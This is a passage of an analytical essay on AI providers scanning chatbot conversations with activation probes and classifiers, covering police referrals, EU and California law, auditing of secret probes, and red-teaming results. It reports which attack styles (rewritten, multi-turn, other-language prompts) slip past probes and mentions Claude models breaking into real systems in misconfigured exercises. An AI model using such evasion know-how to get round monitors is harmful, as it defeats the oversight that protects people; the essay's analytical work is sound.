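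The police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, according to a BBC account that Oslobođenje republished as *Rekao je ChatGPT-ju da želi da ubije sina, a onda je uhapšen* (2026). An officer in charge said the search confirmed everything OpenAI had reported. The farmer denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense. In Brazil a crime generally begins only when someone starts to carry it out, so investigators were still testing the substances and searching his phone for signs that he had contacted a hired killer, as he had told ChatGPT. Prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC published its account in September.

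According to Rijo, his lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the chat. The police told the BBC that they never received ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI declined to explain why. The missing replies could greatly change how his messages read. For example, "I'll wait for him by the gate" is a threat on its own, but part of a story if the chatbot had just asked what the main character does next. The replies might equally show a chatbot trying to calm someone who insisted that he was serious. In InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), another version of the BBC story, a criminal lawyer argues that courts need the whole conversation to tell whether the chatbot merely reacted to the user or steered the exchange.

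A second Florida case is the most plausible example of an averted threat. In May the FBI told police in Palm Beach County that a young bank analyst had been telling ChatGPT since March how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (2026), the police then identified her and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since the break-up. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included stalking and received eight years' probation. The newspaper's review of court records counts at least one conviction from this kind of prosecution, but Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that the judge withheld a formal finding of guilt as part of the plea deal.

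OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), the entry for this case in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, states that the referral "plausibly prevented harm". That is a reasonable guess but weak evidence, since an AI system wrote the text and the OECD does not endorse it as its own view. Nobody can know what the man would have done. The better argument for the referral is that he was already stalking the woman and, according to Huxiu, confirmed to ChatGPT that she did not know about his threats.

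OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in a quarter and wrote that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI supported this claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. The Brazilian case cannot yet support the claim, because no court has decided whether there was a plot.

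*FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, reports that French police arrested a man in April after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. They found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody the authorities hospitalized him against his will. This could be seen as a false alarm or as a sick man getting help, and the summary doesn't give enough detail to settle which.

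These cases can't be used to estimate how often referrals are wrong, because the public mostly hears about referrals that lead to an arrest. A person whom the police rule out has little reason to tell a newspaper.

### What a score can prove

Where the reports describe the evidence, it consisted of what people had written, what police found in a search, or messages sent to someone else. No report mentions a detector's score as evidence, and a probe's score would add little to the evidence police relied on.

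A probe's score indicates how closely the activations for a piece of text resemble those for the harmful examples used in training, many of which a language model may have written. A high score can be a good reason to look at the text. It does not show who was typing, which matters when a family shares an account, or whether the user was serious or did anything afterwards. An expert with the same model, probe and text could recompute the score and confirm that the provider had reported it correctly, but the classification could still be wrong.

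A provider might answer by citing the precision of its system as a whole. In the illustrative example, 62% of the exchanges that pass both checks are harmful, which exceeds the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained the flaw in this reasoning in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. If the organisers sue a random spectator, the probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%. Hardly anyone thinks the spectator should lose, because the figure describes the crowd and the organisers have no evidence about this person in particular.

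The comparison with the rodeo is imperfect, because a probe responds to what the user wrote, whereas the rodeo figure does not depend on anything the spectator did. But the 62% is still an average over very different people. The right figure might be 5% for a security researcher and 95% for someone who had just asked how to spread a poison through a ventilation system. A court would want to know which kind of user it was judging, and it could learn that only from the conversation and the surrounding facts.

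To contest a flag, an accused person would need to see the complete conversation and know what the probe was trained to detect. It would also help to know how often the probe flags similar but harmless conversations. If the rate were one in nine, for example, a lawyer could tell the court. An expert with access to the probe could also replace the alarming words one at a time and compare the scores. If the score fell sharply when "kill" became "stop", the probe had probably responded to the word itself.

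Providers have an understandable reason not to let people test a probe freely, since anyone who can do so can also learn how to evade it. A court could let an expert examine the probe in confidence, but someone who has only lost an account usually has no court to ask. Whether the law entitles users to an explanation is a separate question.

Deleting conversations usually protects privacy, but it can hurt a user who was flagged by mistake. If the provider keeps the flag and discards the text, the user cannot show that a flagged question was, for example, about a novel. A San Francisco father whom Google had wrongly flagged had the opposite problem, because Google kept his data and locked him out of it. A provider could avoid both problems by giving the user a copy of the flagged exchange before acting against the account.

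### Whether a human reviewer solves the problem

Companies usually offer human review as the safeguard against false accusations. This is clearly better than reporting users to the police based on a detector alone, because a reviewer can notice that a bomb plot is part of a novel, or that a question about ricin comes from a student who pasted in a homework sheet.

But human review is itself an intrusion, and its extent depends on how conversations are filtered beforehand. If employees in the illustrative example read everything that the probe flagged, they would read about 56 harmless conversations for every harmful one. With an automated second check between the probe and the reviewers, they would read 1,310 conversations, of which about 500 were harmless. The automated check protects users' privacy better than the reviewers do, and it works best if it runs before they read anything. Users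 will normally never find out that an employee has read their harmless conversation, so they cannot object.

A reviewer may also be less accurate than people expect. When nearly everything in a queue is harmless, reviewers get used to clearing items. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports this effect in volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading chats is a different task, and the experiment concerned missed targets, not false alarms. It still suggests that reviewing a queue with a precision of 1.8% would be a poor choice for the only step in the system that uses human judgment.

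Reviewers can also wrongly uphold a false flag, because the flag leads them to expect that something is wrong. Google said that its staff review what its image classifier flags before the company reports it, and the staff who reviewed the father's photos upheld the flag. They could see the photos but didn't know that the nurse had asked for them. Chat reviewers similarly know only what is in the conversation and the account.

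A human reviewer reads the same words that set off the detector and may be misled by them, so the review is not the independent second check that the calculation assumes. Independent evidence has to come from somewhere else. In the bank analyst's case, it came from the texts on his former girlfriend's phone, which neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's reviewers could have seen. The Brazilian police seized the farmer's phone to look for evidence of that kind, but he was already in custody by then.

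A company that refers only the most serious cases can defend acting before such evidence exists, because a child's life may depend on a few days. Permanently banning a user that early is much harder to defend, because a ban can nearly always wait until the user has had a chance to reply.

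## Transparency obligations and outside checks

Users whose consumer accounts Anthropic has banned can still log in to export their conversations, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A banned user can therefore get the text needed for an appeal, but may not know which exchange led to the ban or what kind of detector flagged it.

A provider can disclose four things about scanning: that it happens, what it targets, how often it errs, and what the provider did to a given user. Every user needs to know that scanning happens, ideally before typing anything, because someone who knows can leave out a name or use another service. Users also have an interest in what it targets, but journalists, regulators and campaign groups are more likely to notice when a provider adds a target. Error rates help a court weigh a flag and a business choose a provider. Only the affected user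 needs to know what the provider did in their case, since an appeal would be nearly impossible without that information and publishing it would invade their privacy.

### Notice, access and explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR requires some disclosure of everything on this list except error rates. Under Article 13, a company that collects data from people must tell them its purposes, its legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. It does not have to name each detector. A privacy policy that mentions "preventing misuse" covers a probe for nerve agents and arguably one for political extremism. Article 13 also requires new notice before a company uses data for a new purpose, but this does little to prevent function creep if the original purpose is worded broadly, because few later uses will count as new purposes. A regulator could object that such wording breaks Article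 5, which requires purposes to be specific.

Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. The copy should usually include any probe score the provider has stored under their account, but it can't include scores the provider has discarded. People can also ask who received their data, but Article 4 doesn't count public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry as recipients, so a user might not learn of a police referral this way.

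Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic account ban might qualify if the user needs the account for work, but a refusal to answer a question about bleach would probably not. Where Article 22 allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the user has consented, the user can demand that a person reconsider it. The *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores suggests that a provider cannot avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the detector flags.

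The user can also ask how the system reached such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. By that standard, giving a banned user the thousands of weights in a probe would not be enough either. The Court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. For a probe, this could mean showing that the score would have fallen below the threshold without a specific sentence. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

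### The Digital Services Act and whether it covers chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, such as social networks and search engines. Its text, as the Council of the EU (2022) published it, contains more specific duties about moderation than the GDPR does:

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation tools in the terms of service, including algorithmic decisions and human review | All intermediaries |
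| 15 | Report at least once a year on moderation, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | All intermediaries except most small firms |
| 17 | Give users clear reasons for a restriction, including whether automated tools detected the content | Hosting services |
| 18 | Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Hosting services |
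| 20 | Run a free complaints system whose decisions do not rest on automation alone | Online platforms, except most small firms |

Article 15 is the only one of these duties that concerns error rates, and a company could satisfy it with a single overall figure that hides a probe's high error rate. Suppose the company takes 10,000 actions in a year. Image matching leads to 9,900 of them, with an error rate of 0.1%, and a probe leads to the other 100, of which 60 are mistakes. The combined error rate is about 0.7%, although the probe's error rate is 60%.

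Article 17 would help a wrongly flagged user most, but it applies only to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because people expect to return to old conversations, so by using the chatbot they implicitly ask OpenAI to store their prompts. They also report the opposing view of the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues that users request information from a language model and hardly provide any, since the model writes the text.

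Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument about prompts, because users plainly want a saved chat history. Their argument is weaker when the provider deletes a conversation after answering. A business customer with zero data retention might therefore give up a right to reasons in return for more privacy.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that previously contained only Google Search and Bing. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) explains that the Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service because it answers prompts and also searches the web. The 159.1 million in the title are monthly EU users of the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations involve no search and that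 it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, so the uncertainty affects about half of queries.

The companies also disagree about how much of a chatbot the DSA covers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ordinary chat interface among the services it reports on. Anthropic maintains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the DSA covers only some features of Claude.ai.

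Even if a chatbot is a hosting service, Article 17 is a poor fit for a blocked reply. It covers restrictions imposed because the user's own information is illegal or breaks the terms, but Anthropic's system may block a reply because of what Claude was about to write. Article 17 is a much better fit for a ban based on what the user typed. It requires hosting services to give reasons, whereas OpenAI writes in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it "may" notify users with details and reasons.

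Hosting status would give European users a right to reasons, but it would also make some police referrals compulsory. Under Article 18, a provider that becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatens someone's life must promptly inform the authorities. A probe's score is weak evidence of any crime, so it probably does not make the provider aware by itself, but an employee's reading of the conversation may.

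### Laws about dangerous models

Two newer sets of rules deal with the risks that Anthropic's and Google's probes are meant to reduce. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, among other risks, and lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard.

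Signatories to the code describe their safeguards in reports to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator should learn about an important probe. The public may learn less, because the code requires published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it lets companies remove details that would weaken a safeguard.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon, so the law covers the risk that a nerve agent probe is meant to detect, but mostly not ordinary computer crime. Developers may redact these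 documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain why in general terms and keep the full version for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives their published descriptions some legal force.

The GDPR and the DSA give some rights to people flagged by activation scanning, but a company can comply by referring to "automated systems" without mentioning activations. The AI Act's code and SB 53 require companies to explain how they stop dangerous misuse, but neither gives notice or an appeal to a user whom a probe has wrongly flagged.

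Anthropic's DSA report for May to December 2025 does not mention probes, although Anthropic was testing one on live traffic throughout December and published a paper about it in January. The report describes the company's classifiers as Claude models that Anthropic has prompted or fine-tuned to detect violations. The omission does not necessarily violate the DSA, since the trial may not have restricted anyone and may have concerned features outside the law's scope. Still, a European user who consulted only this transparency report would not have learned that activation scanning existed.

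### What companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures every six months, but they count different things. These figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026):

| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests for content | 146 | In separate reports |
| Government requests for other data | 620 | In separate reports |
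| Emergency requests | 28 | In separate reports |
| Reports to NCMEC | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Banned accounts | Not on this page | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | Not on this page | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | Not on this page | 42,000 |

The number of government requests to OpenAI is growing quickly, but it does not measure scanning because the requests concern data that OpenAI already held. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and 224 for other data. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests.

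OpenAI says it may file several child safety reports about one user or one image, so its total of 126,597 reports may exceed the number of offenders. The two companies' totals also cannot be used to tell which chatbot has the bigger problem, because they depend on how many people use each service and what it lets them upload or create.

Anthropic usefully sorts its reports by how it found the material. Matching against known images, which makes few mistakes, produced 12,614 reports, or 84% of the total. A classifier for new images produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned offences such as grooming, which leaves 254 unaccounted for. There is no similar breakdown for bans, though one could show how many began with a probe, a text classifier or a complaint.

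The 11.4 million bans are hard to interpret. They are nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025, and the page reporting them does not explain the increase. Anthropic bans people for dangerous requests, but also for opening an account in a country it does not serve. The number of bans it overturned was about 11% of the number of appeals, but this is not the error rate of its detectors, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal and an innocent person may simply move to another chatbot. The figures establish only that Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in six months, which is enough to show that the appeals process matters.

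Google publishes less about its chatbot specifically. Its DSA report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not the Gemini app. Google also publishes how many reports it sends to NCMEC but does not specify what share involves AI, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Neither the DSA report nor the NCMEC figures show how many Gemini users Google has banned or how many have appealed.

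None of these pages includes the numbers that would help most in judging activation scanning: how many exchanges a probe flagged, how many of those an employee read, and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI reports one quarterly total for police referrals but not how many of them proved mistaken. Anthropic's page has no total for referrals.

Companies could probably produce much of this. Microsoft says that Bing tracks precision and error rates for the classifiers and filters that flag users' searches and prompts, and that human reviewers oversee the figures. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention every six months, and Constantin reported that the first is due in early 2027. These reports would be a good place to publish the outcomes of referrals.

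### Whether disclosure helps people evade the scan

The risk of informing criminals is a poor reason for providers to hide from the public that they scan activations. Anthropic and Google have both published papers about their probes, including the formulas, and evidently thought the risk acceptable.

Naming the targets reveals little more, because anyone who wants help with a nerve agent can assume that the provider is looking for such requests. The exact boundary is more sensitive, because a large set of examples labelled harmful and harmless would show an attacker which disguises work. A provider can instead publish a definition and a few clear cases on each side, much as Anthropic has done for its cyber classifiers.

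Some error rates are also safer to publish than others. Attackers can learn almost nothing about evading a probe from its false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it wrongly flags. The share of attacks it misses could help them if the provider broke it down by language or technique. If a probe missed 5% of attacks in English and 60% in another language, publishing both numbers would show attackers which language to use. Providers could give that breakdown to a regulator and publish only the false positive rate.

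The objection is strongest against telling users that the system has flagged them, because an attacker who learns of every failed attempt can keep rewording the request until one version gets through. But a visible block already reveals the failure, even without an explanation. Saying that a cybersecurity classifier caused the block, as Anthropic does for software developers, helps an honest user much more than it helps the attacker.

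Silent flags are different because the user does not know about them. Telling someone immediately that a reviewer is reading their messages about a planned murder could ruin an investigation, and immediate notice could also prompt an attacker to open a new account. These are good reasons to delay notice, but they are much weaker once the provider has cleared the person or the investigation has ended.

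Publishing the probe's weights would do little harm if the model itself is closed. An attacker who obtained the weights could not calculate a score without the model's activations, and for a model like Claude, only Anthropic and the companies that host it can compute those. The weights would be dangerous only alongside a model that anyone can download. For a closed model, publishing them would also do little good, since the public could not tell from a list of numbers what the probe detects.

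### Public verification of a secret list

Client-side scanning raised the same problem in a sharper form, because the list of abuse images has to stay secret. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic methods that let the public check some facts about such a list without seeing it. They propose three checks:

- Outside groups certify the list, and anyone can verify that the company is using the version they approved.
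- The company proves that a particular lawful image, such as a famous protest photograph, is not on the list.
- Users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their files.

Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot make a list trustworthy. The certifying groups could be careless or under pressure from the same government, and a proof that one photograph is absent from the list doesn't show whether another is on it. But a company that wanted to add political images would have to deceive or recruit several organisations and hope that nobody asked about one of those images. Apple's plan to publish a checksum offered less assurance, because it could show that everyone had the same list but not that any particular picture was absent.

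### Carrying the checks over to probes

A probe has no list of images, but a provider could ask outside groups to certify its weights, using a cryptographic commitment. On the day it turns on the probe, it publishes

C = H(w, b, t, r)

The weights w, the constant b and the threshold t determine which activations the probe flags. H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and r is a long random number that stops outsiders from testing guesses. The fingerprint C reveals nothing useful about the probe, and the provider cannot feasibly find different weights that produce the same one. If a dispute arises a year later, the provider can give w, b, t and r to a court's expert, who recalculates C and confirms that these are the weights and threshold from the published date.

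Any change alters the fingerprint, C. If the provider lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7, the public would see a new value of C and could ask why. A harmless retraining would also change C, so the provider would have to publish a reason with each new commitment.

A commitment also does not show that the servers use the committed probe. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets the provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. This is fairly manageable for a linear probe, because the calculation is small. However, the proof would start from the activations, and the provider could supply false ones. Proving that the activations came from the real model would mean covering the model's own calculations too, which are about 143,000 times as large as the probe's for a model with 27 billion parameters. Sealed hardware that reports which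 software it runs would be a more practical way to check that step.

Proving that lawful content is absent from a list is harder to adapt to probes. A fingerprint is either on a list or not, but a probe gives a score to every conversation anyone could write. The nearest equivalent is a test in which a trade union, a clinic and a newspaper could each submit lawful conversations, and an auditor could confirm that the committed probe doesn't flag them. If it flagged none of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate for conversations of that kind would very probably be below 0.1% (if it were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%). On a service with 100 million such conversations, that could still mean up to 100,000 wrong flags. The test would also miss a hidden target, like the faces in Jain and colleagues' experiment, unless someone thought to check for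 it.

Such tests need a published definition of the target, because without one nobody can tell whether a result is a mistake or intended policy. The definition should state what the probe looks for, what it should ignore, and what actions can follow a flag. Readable rules like GAVEL's would make it easier to compare the definition with the detector.

Delayed notice of mistakes is easier to adapt. A provider could tell users, perhaps 90 days later, that an employee had read one of their exchanges and found it harmless. Many people would dislike receiving this message, but that is a weak reason to withhold it. The provider would have to keep a record of the review until it sent the notice, and it would not notify users whom the reviewer wrongly judged guilty.

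Only someone with access to the provider's systems could check for undisclosed probes. An auditor could list the detectors running on the servers, compare the training examples with the published definition, and look at the log of what employees read. A random sample of 400 flagged exchanges would be enough to estimate precision to within about five percentage points. The auditor would have to read those exchanges, so the check would also intrude on users' privacy. Giving the auditor activations instead of text would not solve this, because the text can often be recovered from them.

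| Check | What it would prove | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Committed weights | The provider has not secretly swapped the probe it later produces | Whether the servers use it, and whether other probes exist |
| Published definition | What the provider has promised | Whether the probe keeps to it |
| Tests with lawful conversations | How the probe treats conversations like those tested | Targets that nobody thought to test |
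| Delayed notice | Which users the provider admits it read by mistake | Mistakes that reviewers did not recognise |
| Auditor with access | Which detectors were running, and how often their flags were right | Changes between visits, and anything staff conceal |

An auditor could fill most of the gaps left by the other checks, but only if the provider cannot pick a sympathetic auditor or limit what the auditor sees. The closest existing arrangements have other aims. Outside evaluators under the AI Act's code mainly test whether a model is dangerous and whether people can get around its safeguards, so they are more likely to find attacks that were missed than users who were wronged.

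ChatGPT's designation under the DSA will subject OpenAI to yearly independent audits. OpenAI must also assess risks to fundamental rights, including privacy, and let approved researchers request data. It has until the end of December 2026 to comply. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that the risk assessment must cover. If the Commission agrees, auditors could ask how OpenAI scans ordinary conversations, including whether it uses activations. They may never examine this if the duties cover only web search.

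## What safety the scanning buys, and whether it is proportionate

Whether the intrusion and the false flags are acceptable depends partly on how much harm activation scanning prevents. Most of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which a company has testers attack its own system. Red-teaming measures how hard a safeguard is to get past, but not how many real attacks it has stopped.

### Red-teaming results

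Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had them look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for harmful detail as an unprotected model's answer.

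| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No method worked on all eight questions, so that vulnerability must have produced six or seven answers. The production system had the lowest rate of the four and used 3.5% of the last generation's computing overhead.

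One discovery is very little to base a comparison on. If the production system were as weak as the cascade without a probe, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the last generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers refine their earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The results are good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the computation the safeguard needs without noticeably weakening it, but weak evidence that it made the safeguard stronger.

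The testers were also not the most capable attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a similar attempt on the production system.

Google's results are less reassuring. Kramár and colleagues measured the share of cyberattack prompts that their selected probe missed, and did the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model they used as a second stage:

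| Attack prompts | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in very long texts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Altered with publicly known evasion methods | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten by a language model to evade detection | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did as well as the language model on plain prompts and better on two of the other sets, but it missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks. Combining the two gave a lower weighted error than either alone, although the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

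In Anthropic's stored set of about 7,000 attack exchanges, about 1.4% got a harmful answer past the probe. This does not show that Anthropic's probe is 30 times better than Google's, because the subjects and attacks were different, and Anthropic's probe also scans the reply, where a disguised request is often easier to recognise.

### From tests to harm prevented

Neither company has shown that a probe prevented an attack. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because people who give up before typing anything leave no record.

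A review of four incidents involving Claude provides evidence closer to real harm. In cybersecurity exercises run with the usual safeguards off, Claude models broke into real companies' systems because a configuration mistake had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic later tested its detectors on the transcripts and found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. This suggests that the classifiers can recognise a serious attack in progress. However, no user was trying to evade them, and Anthropic does not specify whether a probe or a text classifier would have blocked the incidents.

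### Attackers who use models that nobody scans

A blocked attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how capable these models are at cyberattacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

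AISI points out that a developer cannot monitor or ban every user once a model's parameters are public. Training the model to refuse does not help much, because people with the parameters can often undo that training. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise concluded that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

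The gap between open models and the top American ones depends on the latest release. In July, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in a joint British and American test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By September, another Chinese company, Zhipu, had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as able to build complete attack programs by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others agree about the model's ability. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and Barry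 also ranks it first among open-weight models in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Some attackers already use open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to AI models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The November attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, so the two statements are compatible.

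A joint report by two US congressional committees, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), cites press accounts of break-ins at several large South Korean banks. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees want the United States to rely less on Chinese models, so they had reason to emphasise the danger, but the case fits the NCSC's description. Scanning conversations with Claude or Gemini would not have detected an attack run on a downloaded model.

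In a made-up example, 100 people try to use a chatbot for a cyberattack, and 40 would succeed without scanning. A probe blocks 90 of the 100, and four of the 10 it misses succeed. Of the 90 it blocks, 30 give up and 60 switch to an open model that gives them half the chance of success, so 12 of those 60 succeed. Scanning cuts successful attacks from 40 to 16, preventing 24. If the open model were as useful for attacks as the chatbot, 24 of the 60 would succeed, and scanning would prevent only 12.

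We don't know how many people would switch. In a review of 102 evaluations of ordinary crime prevention, such as better locks and street lighting, criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of their observations, while in 27% it had also fallen nearby. Downloading a model is probably easier than moving to a new area to commit burglary, but running a large one takes expensive hardware and some skill. Skilled attackers are the most likely to switch, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic's misuse reports may therefore understate their activity.

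Scanning can still give defenders time. If the best closed models are half a year ahead of open ones, defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. That benefit depends on closed models staying ahead. Nearly all this evidence is about cyberattacks, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other abilities, so it is less clear how easily someone seeking help with a nerve agent could find an equally useful open model.

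### The proportionality test

European courts usually assess a limit on privacy in four steps. The measure must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing serious crime. It must be suitable, meaning it can contribute to that aim. It must be necessary, so it fails if a less intrusive measure would work about as well. Finally, its benefits must justify the harm to the people it affects, a step known as balancing.

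In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help investigators. It struck the directive down because it covered people with no connection to crime and did too little to limit who could see the records.

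Courts also consider what happens to the information afterwards. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk surveillance interferes more with privacy at each successive stage, from collecting communications and searching them automatically to having analysts read them and sharing the results. A score that only blocks a reply resembles an early stage, while a referral to the police resembles the last.

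A scan can be proportionate even if it makes frequent errors. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned an EU system that checks data on airline passengers for signs of terrorism and serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, human review found that at least five out of six people the system flagged were false matches. The Court of Justice upheld the system under strict limits, including a human check of each match before the authorities acted on it. It also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria, and warned that people might be unable to challenge a match if nobody could explain it. A probe's weights stay fixed once it is in use, but its score comes without an explanation, so the court's warning applies to it.

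All three rulings concern surveillance that states carry out or require. A company that scans on its own initiative is subject mainly to the GDPR. If its legal basis is "legitimate interests", it must show that the processing is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh those interests. *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerned an engineer whose private employer had read his messages. The European Court of Human Rights told national courts to consider whether the employee had been warned, how far the monitoring went, whether less intrusive methods existed and what the consequences were. These questions fit a chatbot provider well, although it has less power over its users than an employer has over its staff.

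### Whether something less intrusive would work

Necessity depends on the alternatives:

| Alternative | Protection | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Stops casual requests, but determined attackers often get through | Almost none |
| Text classifiers | Similar to a probe, at much higher computing cost | Similar to a probe |
| Identity checks for risky uses | Keeps anonymous users out, but not people with stolen accounts | Links real names to sensitive work |
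| Aggregate analysis | Finds patterns across many accounts, but cannot stop a lone request in time | Software reads the conversations, but staff mostly see summaries of groups |

Refusal training would be preferable to scanning if it worked well enough, because the model has to process the request anyway and no separate detector scores the user. Kramár and colleagues consider current training methods too weak to rely on, and Anthropic's earlier experiments support this view. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude trained to refuse harmful requests. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without a separate safeguard and 4.4% of the time with text classifiers. These prompts were designed to evade refusals, so the 86% does not apply to ordinary harmful requests.

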